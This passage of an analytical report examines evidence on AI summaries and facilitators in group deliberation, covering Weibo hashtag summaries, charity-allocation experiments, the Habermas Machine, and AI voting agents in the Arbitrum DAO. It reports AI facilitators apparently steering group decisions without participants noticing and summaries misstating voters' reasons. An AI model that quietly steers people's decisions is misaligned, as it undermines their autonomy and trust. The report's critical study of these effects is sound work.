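| Summaries | 1.04 | 0.59, from summarizing them |

The summaries were 0.65 points more positive than the posts as a whole. Only 9 percent of that gap came from how Weibo chose the posts, so a perfectly representative selection would have removed little of it.

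The researchers present the selection bias as systematic because the reference posts differed significantly from all posts for 1,939 of the hashtags, or 80 percent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nine posts seldom match a larger group exactly. If sentiment scores followed a bell curve, the researchers' test would find a significant difference between nine randomly chosen posts and a group of 266 about three-quarters of the time. The average gap of 0.06 is better evidence, since random differences should nearly cancel out over 2,421 hashtags. The researchers also noticed that the reference posts tended to come from influential users, such as verified institutions and people with many followers. The cooperative would have a similar problem if its committee gave the model only the comments with the most likes.

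The larger gap, which came from summarizing, has more than one possible explanation. Weibo's AI may favor positive content, and the researchers cite the Chinese government's long-standing promotion of "positive energy" online as part of the background. But a summary that conveys only the main mood of nine posts will also score further from zero than the posts' average, because positive and negative posts partly cancel out in the average. About 71 percent of the summaries were positive, so exaggerating the main mood on every hashtag would raise the overall average. Making every mood 2.3 times as strong would have raised it from 0.45 to 1.04 without any preference for positive posts. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing whether summaries of mostly negative posts were even more negative than the posts themselves.

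Sentiment also differs from stance. A cheerful post may celebrate a new rule or its defeat, so a positive summary doesn't always lean toward one side of a dispute.

### Why the Weibo summaries had no measurable effect

At the time, Weibo had summaries for some trending hashtags and not for others. The researchers compared 2,209 hashtags that had summaries with 2,728 that did not, and analyzed positive and negative summaries separately. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much sentiment changed over time in the two groups. For example, if later posts became more positive by 0.10 where there was a positive summary and by 0.08 where there was none, the estimated effect would be 0.02.

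Neither positive nor negative summaries had a significant effect, with estimates of −0.04 and 0.01 respectively. *First Impressions*, by contrast, reports that both kinds of summary influenced what 278 people thought of products on Amazon, and that negative summaries had a larger effect.

With the usual allowance for chance, a positive summary could have raised the average sentiment of later posts by at most about 0.04. This is far less than the 0.65 by which the summaries overstated positivity, but it is an average over everyone who posted, including people who never saw a summary. Weibo users had to open the hashtag, scroll down to a folded summary, and click it to read the full text on another page. If only one in twenty people who posted did this, an average effect of 0.04 would mean a shift of 0.8 among those who did. The study is therefore good evidence that this feature, in this position,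 hardly changed overall sentiment, but much weaker evidence about its effect on people who read the summaries.

The timing could also have hidden an effect. The researchers counted posts from the last day a hashtag was trending as "before" the summary, but Weibo usually adds the summary on a day when the hashtag is trending, so some of these posts may have come from people who had already seen it. The result stayed the same when they excluded hashtags that had trended more than once, but this check addresses only exposure on earlier days, not on the last one.

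The researchers suggest that people visit social media to interact with others, so they pay less attention to a summary than shoppers who want to decide quickly. Readers may also mainly notice the parts that fit what they already think. By May 2025, Weibo had given the summaries their own tab on its website, making them easier to find, so the effect may have changed since.

### How a wrong count could come true

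If people respond to a reported majority, a mistaken count could become more accurate over time. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any study.

All 100 members of the cooperative comment on income-based rent, 55 in favor and 45 against. The AI mistakes ten opponents for supporters and reports a split of 65 to 35. A month later, the committee asks for comments again. By then, some opponents may have switched to the side that seems to be winning, and others may have decided that commenting is pointless. In each of the last three rows of the table, support among the comments reaches about 65 percent.

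| What happens after the report | Members in favor | Members against | Comments in favor | Comments against | Support among comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 55 | 45 | 55 | 45 | 55% |
| Conformity: 10 opponents switch | 65 | 35 | 65 | 35 | 65% |
| Silence: 15 opponents stop commenting | 55 | 45 | 55 | 30 | 65% |
| Both: 3 switch and 11 stop commenting | 58 | 42 | 58 | 31 | 65% |

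If the AI counted the second round perfectly, it would again report 65 percent support. An auditor who compared that report with the comments would find no error, and the committee might take the matching reports as proof that the first was right. If the AI again overstated support by ten points, it would report 75 percent and put more pressure on the remaining opponents.

A secret ballot would show 65 percent support if ten opponents had really changed their minds, but 55 percent if opponents had only gone quiet or if the ten had switched only in public. Only real changes of mind could contribute to value drift, and only if they lasted. Opponents' silence could still affect the decision if the committee relied on comments instead of a vote.

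Each step has some evidence. The experiment by Govers and colleagues supports conformity, but it measured opinions soon after people read the thread and did not feed their answers into a new count. The evidence for silence is less direct. Heseltine and colleagues found lower engagement, but this changes the percentages only if a larger share of one side withdraws. If a third of each side stopped commenting, about 37 supporters and 30 opponents would remain, and support would still be 55 percent.

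Hotel reviews may be an example of the whole process. *The Effect of Review Summary* (2025) compares matched hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia. After TripAdvisor introduced AI summaries of reviews, its reviews became fewer and shorter, and their average ratings rose. Guests may have adjusted their ratings to a favorable summary, or dissatisfied guests may have stopped writing. Ratings could also have risen because the summaries helped people choose hotels that suited them.

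*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) simulated pluralistic ignorance with language models in place of people. Eighty percent of the simulated participants privately opposed a policy but had instructions that gave them a false idea of the consensus. Between 55 and 65 percent conformed, whether the group had 10 members or 40. The dissenters also had instructions to share their thoughts "while fitting in", so the experiment partly built in the conformity it measured.

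Goglia and colleagues studied more than 6,000 threads in a Reddit community where people judge everyday moral dilemmas and the site eventually reveals the most popular verdict. No AI was involved. After the reveal, people kept discussing but gave fewer verdicts and used more persuasive language. Their verdicts usually stayed on the same positive or negative side as the majority's, but they diverged from its specific verdict.

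Goglia and colleagues interpret this as anti-conformity, a tendency to move away from the majority. Another explanation is that people who agree with a published verdict have little reason to repeat it, so more of the later comments come from people who disagree. The same could happen in the cooperative. If 15 of the 55 supporters saw the 65 percent figure, considered the matter settled and didn't comment again, the next round would contain 40 comments in favor and 45 against, and reported support would fall to 47 percent.

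### Cause in simulated threads and on real platforms

The simulated threads provide the clearest causal evidence. Govers and colleagues controlled the comments, the tone and the reading time, so they could attribute the difference in conformity to the percentages. This control also limits how far the result applies. People on a real platform can skip the summary, read for an hour, or recognize a commenter whose judgment they distrust. They also see many summaries over several months, and could come to rely on the counts more, or trust them less if they keep contradicting what friends say.

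Platform data include these habits, but the platform usually decides where a summary appears, and its reasons may be related to the outcome. Weibo activated summaries for a hashtag only after enough users had requested them. The readers of those hashtags may have been more curious, or the events more confusing. The researchers matched hashtags with and without summaries by length, type, popularity and time on the trending list, and checked that sentiment had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand. These steps make the comparison more credible, but the two groups' discussions might still have developed differently without summaries.

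*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) relies on a similar assumption. It studies Reddit communities after Google introduced AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results. Communities with ordinary content, which the Overviews draw on, gained 12.0 percent more daily comments than communities for adult content. The number of people commenting rose by 12.4 percent, so the growth came from new participants rather than existing ones writing more. The study would wrongly attribute comments to the Overviews if another change had brought visitors only to the ordinary communities at the same time, but this is less likely because the two groups had followed similar trends until then.

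This increase is consistent with the lower engagement that Heseltine and colleagues found. An answer on Google can lead outsiders to a discussion they didn't know about, while a summary inside the discussion gives people already there less reason to read on. A town that wanted more residents to comment on its budget might hear from more of them if Google's answers led to the discussion, but from fewer if it put a summary in the discussion itself.

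Findings from other platforms differ on how summaries affect later contributions. *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* cites work by Alavi and Nozari (2025), who found that product reviews covered a narrower range of topics after summaries appeared, and by Su and colleagues (2024), who found that reviews became richer in content. On video sites, summaries increased audience engagement in one study and reduced it in another. These results may all be correct because the sites and features differ so much.

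A platform could learn more by randomly choosing which discussions display an opinion count to everyone in them. It would also need private surveys to find out what people think when they don't post. Researchers could compare an accurate count with no count, since deliberately showing a real cooperative a false count of 65 percent before a vote would be hard to justify. The comparison would measure how strongly members respond to a reported majority, and therefore how much damage a wrong number could do.

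## Experiments with AI facilitators and mediators in live groups

An AI in a live discussion can react to each message, so it can influence members while they are still making up their minds. It can also do useful things that a fixed summary on a message board can't, such as asking a quiet member what she thinks. In these experiments, whole groups talk and then choose, so researchers can measure how much the AI steers the group as well as how much members' opinions shift.

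### Dividing $7,200 among nine charities

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which groups of three strangers helped divide $7,200 of real donations among nine charities. The 879 participants include about 30 people who took part twice.

Each group had three rounds. In every round, members saw three of the charities, privately wrote down how they would split a budget among them, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then privately wrote down a final split. The facilitator changed each round, in random order. The researchers told participants that groups with more agreement would have more say over where the money went.

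The first study had 204 participants and compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. All three had the same short instruction to help the group explore its options and move toward consensus on an exact split. The second study had 675 participants and compared two Gemini facilitators, each with different instructions, against no facilitator. The summarizing facilitator recapped members' views. The principles-based facilitator looked for common problems, such as one person dominating or everyone agreeing too quickly, and usually responded with a question. Both had instructions to stay neutral and introduce no ideas of their own.

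The main outcome was the change in a consensus score between the first and final splits. Three identical splits score 100, and agreement no better than chance scores 25. The table gives averages per discussion. The last column is the variance in the number of messages each member wrote, so higher values mean less equal participation.

| Facilitator | Rise in consensus score | AI's words | Members' words | Members' messages | Inequality |
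|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: Gemini | 8.9 | 539 | 116 | 10.3 | 1.75 |
| Study 1: Claude | 8.1 | 226 | 122 | 12.4 | 2.51 |
| Study 1: GPT | 5.8 | 579 | 100 | 10.9 | 2.07 |
| Study 2: none | 7.1 | 0 | 134 | 15.0 | 2.22 |
| Study 2: summarizing | 8.5 | 186 | 128 | 14.0 | 2.39 |
| Study 2: principles-based | 7.1 | 120 | 132 | 14.0 | 2.14 |

The differences in consensus among the three companies' models could be due to chance, since each average in the first study has a standard error of about 1.5 points. That study was only large enough to detect moderate differences. It also had no rounds without a facilitator, so it can't show whether any of the models helped. The 7.1 for unaided groups comes from a different experiment with different people.

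The models did behave differently. GPT wrote 85 percent of all the words in its discussions, and Claude wrote 65 percent. Participants preferred Gemini and GPT to Claude, although Claude left them the most room to talk and they felt slightly more heard in its rounds (4.3 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for the others). A company that chose a facilitator by user preference would have picked one of the wordier models.

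Two of the published transcripts also show GPT and Gemini differing in whether they proposed splits of their own. GPT opened one discussion with three ready-made splits, and one member picked the one labeled "urgent need," which gave half the money to Sudan. Offering ready-made splits gives the facilitator some of the power that the proposer has in Romer and Rosenthal's model. In another discussion, Gemini added no numbers of its own but kept returning to a split that one member had mentioned. The researchers chose these transcripts as illustrations, so they don't show how often each model behaved this way.

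### Unchanged consensus and a charity that lost money

In the second study, neither type of facilitator significantly increased consensus. Half of the groups without a facilitator ended with a perfect consensus score of 100, which left little room for improvement. Participants had been promised more influence if they agreed and had no stake in the result, so they may have needed less help agreeing than, for example, members of a cooperative who stand to pay more rent.

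The facilitators may still have changed what the groups agreed on. A consensus score can't detect this, because three members who all choose 40/30/30 score the same as three who all choose 20/40/40. Parisi and colleagues therefore compared each charity's average final share with and without a facilitator. The Global Fund for Women, which supports women-led organizations, received 5.5 percentage points less with the principles-based facilitator and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one.

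These figures apply to rounds in which the fund was one of the three options. If all groups had counted equally, the two shifts together would have cost the fund about $65 of the $6,281 that the second study gave away. It still received $712, slightly more than the one-ninth share it would have had under an equal split. The sum is small, but a city that divided its budget this way could move a lot of money with no noticeable change in how well its meetings went.

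The AI's role in causing the shift is less certain than the p-value (below 0.001) suggests. Parisi and colleagues planned the consensus test in advance and chose their sample size for it, but they describe the steering analysis as exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 comparisons, and on average about one would be significant at the usual 5 percent level by chance. The researchers report no correction for this. A p-value below 0.001 would survive such a correction, but only if they counted the evidence properly when calculating it.

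The paper reports a standard t-test, which assumes that observations are independent, and mentions no adjustment for groups. By the end of a discussion, the three members usually agree, so their three splits contain little more information than one. If the test counted each member separately, treating each group as one observation would turn a p-value of 0.001 into about 0.06. The actual p-value could be far below 0.001, in which case the finding would hold up. The groups with a facilitator may also have liked the fund less from the start by chance, which a comparison of final splits alone can't rule out. The best check would be a new experiment that names this charity in advance and measures how much each group's split changes.

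Parisi and colleagues also report that Gemini increased an animal welfare charity's share in the first study. They had to use the unaided groups from the second study for comparison, so differences between the two sets of participants could explain the increase.

### How repeating a number could steer a group

After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators steer groups by restating outlier proposals. A split that one person mentions in passing becomes a formal option when the facilitator repeats it, and later suggestions tend to stay close to it.

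One group of three had to choose between two animal charities and housing for orphans. One member suggested 40/40/20, another generally preferred animals, and the third had put 50/50/0 but offered to change it. Gemini listed these views and pointed out that 50/50/0 would leave the orphans with nothing. When the first member said 50/50 would be fine, Gemini proposed 50/50/0 to the whole group and repeated the proposal until everyone had accepted. It did ask twice whether anyone wanted to keep something for the orphans, and nobody did.

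A facilitator can therefore influence a decision without misquoting anyone. In the housing cooperative, a member might say "half of income, maybe, I don't know" during a meeting about rent. If the facilitator then writes "one proposal is 50 percent of income," the other members will be discussing a number that the first member suggested only tentatively.

Some evidence supports this explanation. The shifts were larger for charities on which unaided groups varied more, and phrases such as "proposed" and "allocate 50" were common in the facilitators' messages. But repeating outliers could push a charity's share up as easily as down, so this doesn't explain why the women's fund lost money on average. The principles-based facilitator, which mostly asked questions, was also associated with a larger drop than the one assigned to restate what people said. Researchers could test this explanation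 directly by comparing a facilitator that repeats members' numbers with one that summarizes only their reasons.

### Feeling included

Participants in the second study preferred rounds with an AI facilitator. However, two of the three rounds had one, so people choosing at random would have picked an AI round two-thirds of the time. Participants who said they were more invested in the outcome were less likely to prefer the unaided round. Others felt that the AI interrupted, or that their group already agreed and didn't need it.

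Many people who preferred a facilitator said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the table shows no sign of this. Members wrote slightly fewer messages with a facilitator than without one, and participation was about as unequal. Parisi and colleagues call this mismatch an "illusion of inclusion".

The evidence for the illusion is weaker than the phrase suggests, because it comes from people's written explanations at the end. In the surveys after each round, people felt just as heard without a facilitator (4.5 out of 5) as with one (4.4). In the written explanations, people who preferred the summarizing facilitator mentioned its recaps more often than inclusion, and those who preferred the principles-based one mentioned its questions more often than inclusion. Inclusion is the most common reason only when the two groups' comments are combined. Parisi and colleagues also write that participants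 trusted the process more in the conditions where facilitators steered them, but the published questionnaire has no question about trust.

Message counts are also a rough measure of inclusion. A person who writes twice and whose point the facilitator takes up may have more influence than someone who writes six times and gets no response. To measure influence, researchers would have to check which participant's first split was closest to the final one.

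### Inside the Habermas Machine

Some AI systems write for a group instead of taking part in its conversation. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained the Habermas Machine to write group statements. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The members of a group never talk to each other directly. The process takes about 15 minutes per question:

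1. Each member, usually one of five, privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements based on these opinions. The researchers trained it on statements that earlier participants had rated highly.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, judging by that member's opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements.
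5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks the group's winner.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of it. The system then produces revised statements, again by writing candidates and simulating a vote.
7. The members rank the revised statements, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs. Suppose five members of the cooperative discuss rent, and the candidates are income-based rent, the old floor-area rule, and the old rule with a hardship fund. The system predicts that two members will rank income first and the fund second, two will rank the old rule first and the fund second, and one will rank the fund first. The fund wins because it beats each of the other options by three votes to two, even though only one member ranks it first. The rule also prevents several nearly identical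 statements from splitting the vote.

The simulated vote gives every member equal weight, which is a safeguard, but it can only choose among statements the first model has written. If none of the 16 statements mentions the hardship fund, the winning statement won't either, unless someone raises the fund in a critique and the model then includes it. The vote also relies on predictions of members' preferences, which may be less accurate for people who express themselves in unusual ways, making the vote less fair to them.

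### Preferred statements and smaller divisions

To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but were not professionals. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The AI's statements were longer, at 126 words compared with 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length.

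Accounts of this result often overstate it. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, writes that more than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements and mentions evaluations with over 5,700 people. In the original paper, 56 percent is a share of comparisons from an experiment with 439 people, while the 5,700 covers all the experiments. The original paper's one-page summary also says that outside judges considered the AI's statements fairer. According to the detailed results, the judges found them clearer, more informative and less like the writer's own opinion, but no better at summarizing fairly or including the minority's view.

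Participants' critiques improved the statements. In three sets of groups, members chose the revised version over the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. People might like a text more after working on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the system ignored some of them. Groups preferred the statements that incorporated the critiques.

Members also disagreed less afterward. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's percentage of the group from the larger side's. A group split four to one scores 60, and a group split three to two scores 20. Scores rose by about eight points on average, roughly equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent.

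In 75 further groups, members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement stayed the same. This is good evidence that mediation did more than inform people of what others thought. The effect may not be due to the AI, though, because opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won. The study also didn't include groups that talked freely, which is how the cooperative would normally settle the question.

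### Which way opinions moved

The researchers estimated each side's influence on a statement using software that places texts on a scale from agreement to disagreement. The minority made up 29 percent of a group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones, so the critiques gave the minority more influence than was proportional to its size.

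The members' own opinions moved the other way. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 percent, and average ratings shifted toward the majority's side. A dissenter in the cooperative might feel able to accept a decision she had opposed partly because the final text included her objection. That could be a fair compromise, or a generous sentence could have won her agreement with little real concession. Whether she still accepted the decision a few months later would help distinguish the two, but the researchers asked only at the end of the session.

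Tessler and colleagues also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, small groups discussed the same nine questions. Opinions tended to shift in the same direction across groups on five of the questions.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
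| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net-zero carbon emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two shifts and marginal for the other three. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 percent, but that could be due to chance. Most of these shifts look left-leaning, but the ones on national pride and childcare don't.

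Many separate groups may have shifted in similar ways because the arguments for one side are better and people who think them through tend to accept them, or because the same AI leaned the same way in every group. The researchers checked whether groups whose statements leaned further toward a position also moved further toward it, and found no significant relationship. The paper's summary therefore says that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI".

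That conclusion is too strong. The estimated relationship was positive, and the usual margin of error extends to more than twice the estimate. The software's scores are also imprecise, which makes a real relationship harder to detect. Most importantly, comparing groups can't reveal a lean that was the same in all of them. Finding out whether opinions would have shifted anyway would require an assembly on the same questions with human mediators, or with models from several providers.

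### The dispute over agreement as a goal

Critics, several of whom Zaghouani summarizes, object to what the Habermas Machine tries to achieve, however well it works. Volpe points out that Habermas himself did not think discussions should be structured to reach consensus, and argues that a system built to produce agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason with each other on their own terms. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what to optimize, which data to train on and how to combine preferences already settles what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández add that treating democracy as a technical problem takes the politics out of it. Zaghouani concludes that people need to be able to trace and challenge how a statement represents them, not just endorse it.

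The cooperative could easily run into this problem. All 100 members might endorse the sentence "Rent should be fair, affordable and simple to administer." It would score very well but wouldn't resolve their dispute, because they disagree about which of those three goals to compromise on.

Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of the objection in 2024, when they wrote that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view and that people may endorse it because it describes their disagreement fairly. Tessler, Evans and colleagues develop this reply in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026). They define "common ground" as whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement could therefore say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and the cooperative would then know what to vote on. They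 treat the AI's texts as proposals that people can revise or reject, and they don't want the system to make binding policy.

They also concede that optimizing for endorsement in large groups might lead to short, bland statements, that people who never meet may not build the trust they need to carry out a decision together, and that some might exaggerate their views to pull the statement their way. In the 2024 experiments, however, participants said they usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

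The reply is convincing about what the system can write but less convincing about what it tends to write. The system chooses the statement it predicts members will rank highest, and nothing in that procedure rewards it for naming a conflict. The reply also doesn't resolve the objection that members answer the AI instead of each other. Someone who thinks deliberation means having to justify yourself to the people affected will want members to talk to each other, even if the AI's statement is excellent.

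### Facts that only one member knows

AI facilitation has clearer benefits when a group needs to combine scattered information. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a "hidden profile" task, in which nobody can be sure of the right answer until members share what they know. The groups had to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship, meaning the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. The table shows how many of these ratings each source of information contained.

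| Information | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Known only to member 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Known only to member 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Known only to member 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

At first, member 1 sees three exceptional ratings for A, member 2 sees three for B, and member 3 sees three for C. Only the combined information shows that A is best. Real groups often fail at such tasks because they keep discussing what everybody already knows.

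The facilitator was GPT-5, which saw the conversation but not the ratings. After new messages, it scored how helpful three kinds of response would be: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or an argument against the emerging favorite. It sent the highest-scoring response if the score was above 70 out of 100. In some groups everyone saw its messages, while in others each member had a private facilitator.

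Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 percent) chose correctly. With either kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 (56.5 percent) did. The AI didn't have the answer, so it can't have passed the answer on to the groups. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed more of the private information about A, while those with private facilitators spent less time repeating what everyone already knew.

Part of the improvement may have come simply from more groups agreeing. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for A, and the facilitators also made unanimous votes much more common. If 60 percent of the unaided groups were unanimous, the effect that Córdova and colleagues report for private facilitators would raise that share to about 86 percent. If unanimous groups were right equally often with and without a facilitator, correct decisions would then rise from 33 to 47 percent without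 anyone reasoning better. That would account for more than half of the improvement.

One of the paper's supplementary results points the same way. In some groups, no member had enough information by the end of the discussion to identify A as the best candidate. Without a facilitator, 1 of 8 such groups still voted unanimously for A, compared with 6 of 11 with a facilitator. These numbers are very small, but better information can't easily explain the difference. Counting the groups in which at least two members chose A would show how much the facilitator would help under majority voting, which most cooperatives use.

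The researchers note that earlier work found AI facilitation increased information sharing without reliably improving decisions. They suggest that their facilitator may have done better because it targeted three known causes of failure and chose when to intervene. The study compared groups using it with groups that had no facilitator, so a trained human might do as well or better.

### Talking to an AI before talking to each other

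AI can also be used only before the discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* reports an experiment in which 1,173 Americans, in groups of three, discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid, or live facial recognition by the police. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew, what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

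The researchers rated the discussions on an established index that includes giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for compromise. Groups that talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that watched the video, so about 62 percent of them beat the median video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the groups that reflected in writing, which did no better than the video groups. The improvement was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed.

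The same language model, Google's Gemma 4, served as both the chatbot and the judge, which weakens the scoring because people may have picked up phrases from the chatbot that Gemma tends to rate highly. The researchers found that a second Google model's scores agreed well with Gemma's, and they checked 108 messages by hand, so such borrowing is less likely to explain the whole effect. Human judges who didn't know which group had talked to the chatbot would be a better test.

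The experiment found no sign that the chatbot steered people. Opinions moved in the same direction in all three conditions, by between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. But more of the people who talked to the AI changed their rating early. During the seven minutes, 30 percent of them did so, compared with 17 percent of those who watched the video. The video groups caught up during the discussion. Researchers who had stopped after the chatbot conversation would have concluded that the AI changed people's opinions, when it may only have sped up a change that discussion would have produced anyway.

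Because this chatbot had careful instructions to stay neutral, the result doesn't extend to an ordinary assistant, which people usually ask for answers.

### Testing decisions with and without a right answer

Some questions in the rent dispute have a right answer, such as whether the new rent would cover the cost of the roof and whether a member's income qualifies for a discount. Others do not, such as whether richer neighbors should pay more for the same flat.

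For the first kind, researchers can build a task like the professorship one and count correct decisions. If the facilitator moves groups toward candidate A, it has helped them, and the size of the shift measures how much. Researchers could use the same test to compare two companies' facilitators. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that their result leaves open whether such a facilitator helps when there is no correct answer.

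Questions of values have no known correct answer against which to check a group's decision. If an AI facilitator raises the cooperative's average support for income-based rent from 50 to 60 percent, members may have come to understand each other, or the AI may have pushed them. Greater agreement is also ambiguous, since a group can agree because it found a good compromise or because its quietest member gave up. Satisfaction isn't a reliable test either, because people in the charity experiment liked facilitators that had no measurable effect on consensus.

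Researchers can still test whether the result depends on things that shouldn't matter. Many similar groups could discuss the same question, some with one company's AI facilitator, some with another's, some with a trained human and some with no facilitator. If members start with the same range of views but one company's groups regularly end up favoring higher rents for the rich, the choice of company has affected their decision, even if nobody can say which rent is right. Researchers could also ask members privately, some weeks later, whether they still stand by the decision, and look separately at the answers of those who began in the minority.

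*How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a spring 2026 experiment in which about 400 Finnish university students deliberated on the use of AI in higher education. The researchers separately varied whether students used AI to learn about the topic and whether AI helped combine their viewpoints. They measured knowledge, which can be scored as right or wrong, and attitudes, where changes can only be compared between groups.

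## Evidence from communities and governments that already use AI

Unlike most volunteers in experiments, communities that already use AI have to live with what they decide, and some have used it for months. Most have nothing to compare their decisions with, because nobody knows how the same community would have voted without the AI.

The best-documented cases are decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), online bodies whose members vote on proposals with blockchain tokens. More tokens usually mean more votes, and members can lend their votes to a delegate who follows the debates for them. Most DAO debates and votes are public, so outsiders can check much of what happened.

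### A pool of votes for small holders

The Arbitrum DAO governs Arbitrum, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, and its members vote with a token called ARB. In September 2024, the DAO lent the voting power of 7 million ARB from its treasury to a pool run by the company Event Horizon, so that people with few tokens could have a real say. By May 2025 the pool was the DAO's 19th largest delegate, according to L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*. L2BEAT, itself a delegate, had voted for the loan.

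Event Horizon's reports priced ARB at about 50 cents, so 7 million ARB was worth around $3.5 million. Shreves, in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, writes that more than 200 AI agents on Event Horizon's platform processed over $204 million in votes. But Event Horizon (2024) published the $204 million figure in October 2024, when people still did all the voting, and in December it was still only exploring the idea of agents. The total also covers several DAOs and counts the same tokens again at every vote. Arbitrum's share was $56.8 million, equivalent to roughly 16 votes by a pool worth $3.5 million.

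Members of the pool voted among themselves, and the pool then cast all 7 million ARB for the winning option. The company had estimated a few thousand voters, but for the first six months it got between 10 and 15 per proposal. Its users said they didn't have time to read the forums and attend the calls.

In early 2025, Event Horizon let each user set up an AI agent by answering a few questions, which took less than two minutes. The agent read each proposal and the forum debate about it, voted according to the user's stated preferences, and recorded a reason. Users could see in advance how their agent would vote and overrule it, but if they did nothing, it kept voting.

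| Period | Votes in the pool, per proposal |
|---|---|
| Before the loan | About 7 |
| October 2024 | 15 |
| December 2024 | About 18 |
| Early 2025, two weeks after the agents arrived | About 150 |
| June 2025 | 218 |
| December 2025 | 371 |
| February 2026 | 1 |
| March 2026 | 2 |
| April to May 2026 | 0 |

The last six rows give figures for single proposals or approximate levels, not averages over many votes, but the agents clearly raised the number of votes. It is harder to say whether they raised the number of people taking part. In L2BEAT's thread, the delegate organization SEEDGov pointed out that only 18 individuals had voted in December, while Event Horizon now reported 187 active agents, and asked who controlled them. Event Horizon had recently caught somebody using multiple accounts to vote. It responded by routing all votes through agents, blocking suspicious internet addresses,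 and giving itself access to every user's conversations with their agent.

### What members could see

Besides voting, the agents could summarize forum discussions, describe the general mood among delegates, and translate for users in private chats. Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]* reports that several users had begun asking for help with proposals in other languages, which the company had not planned for. A member who reads little English could now follow a debate they couldn't follow before. But only that member and the company could see whether the summary favored one side.

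The public texts are easier to check. After each vote, Event Horizon posted a summary of its voters' reasons on the Arbitrum forum. The summary for a plan to diversify the DAO's treasury records nine mentions of arguments in favor and two against, yet the pool voted against the plan. Most opponents may have given no reason, but a delegate who read only the list of reasons would have misjudged what the pool wanted. The summary for OpCo, a proposed management body, also lists more themes in favor (four) than against (two), though the pool voted against the proposal.

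According to another summary, supporters of a grant program "almost universally" saw it as a way to empower the community and build a support network. This is an odd description of a grant program, and it closely resembles the main argument in the summary for a proposal about community events. The agents may have given similar stock reasons for both proposals, or the summarizer may have mixed them up. To find out, an auditor would need the agents' individual reasons, which the company had not published when it introduced the agents.

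These summaries came out after the pool had voted. Event Horizon also posted a report on a proposal before the DAO voted, when it could still influence other members. The proposal would lower the quorum, the minimum turnout for changes to the DAO's constitution, from 5 to 4.5 percent. According to the report, 178 of 191 voters supported it. The report listed the best arguments against the proposal and included a staged debate between two agents, "Alice" for and "Bob" against, who agreed on safeguards such as an expiry date.

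The report gave each side a "conviction" score out of 100 before and after the debate. Supporters went from 85 to 90 and opponents from 60 to 80. The company had hoped to lower the more convinced side's score a little, but it rose. It's unclear what the opponents' score measures. The report attributes their increase to safeguards that met many of their concerns, which makes sense only if a higher score means more support for the proposal. In that case, the opponents were already fairly supportive at 60.

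In the experiment by Govers and colleagues, readers moved toward a reported majority, and 178 out of 191 is a very large majority. The DAO's constitution did set the quorum at 4.5 percent by February 2026, but this doesn't show that the report steered the delegates, because the proposal already had broad support and there was no randomly chosen group of delegates who didn't see the report. Event Horizon planned to post such counts routinely, shortly after each proposal appeared, which would have given every member an early poll of AI agents to read before forming a view.

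### Why 95 percent accuracy can still give the wrong result

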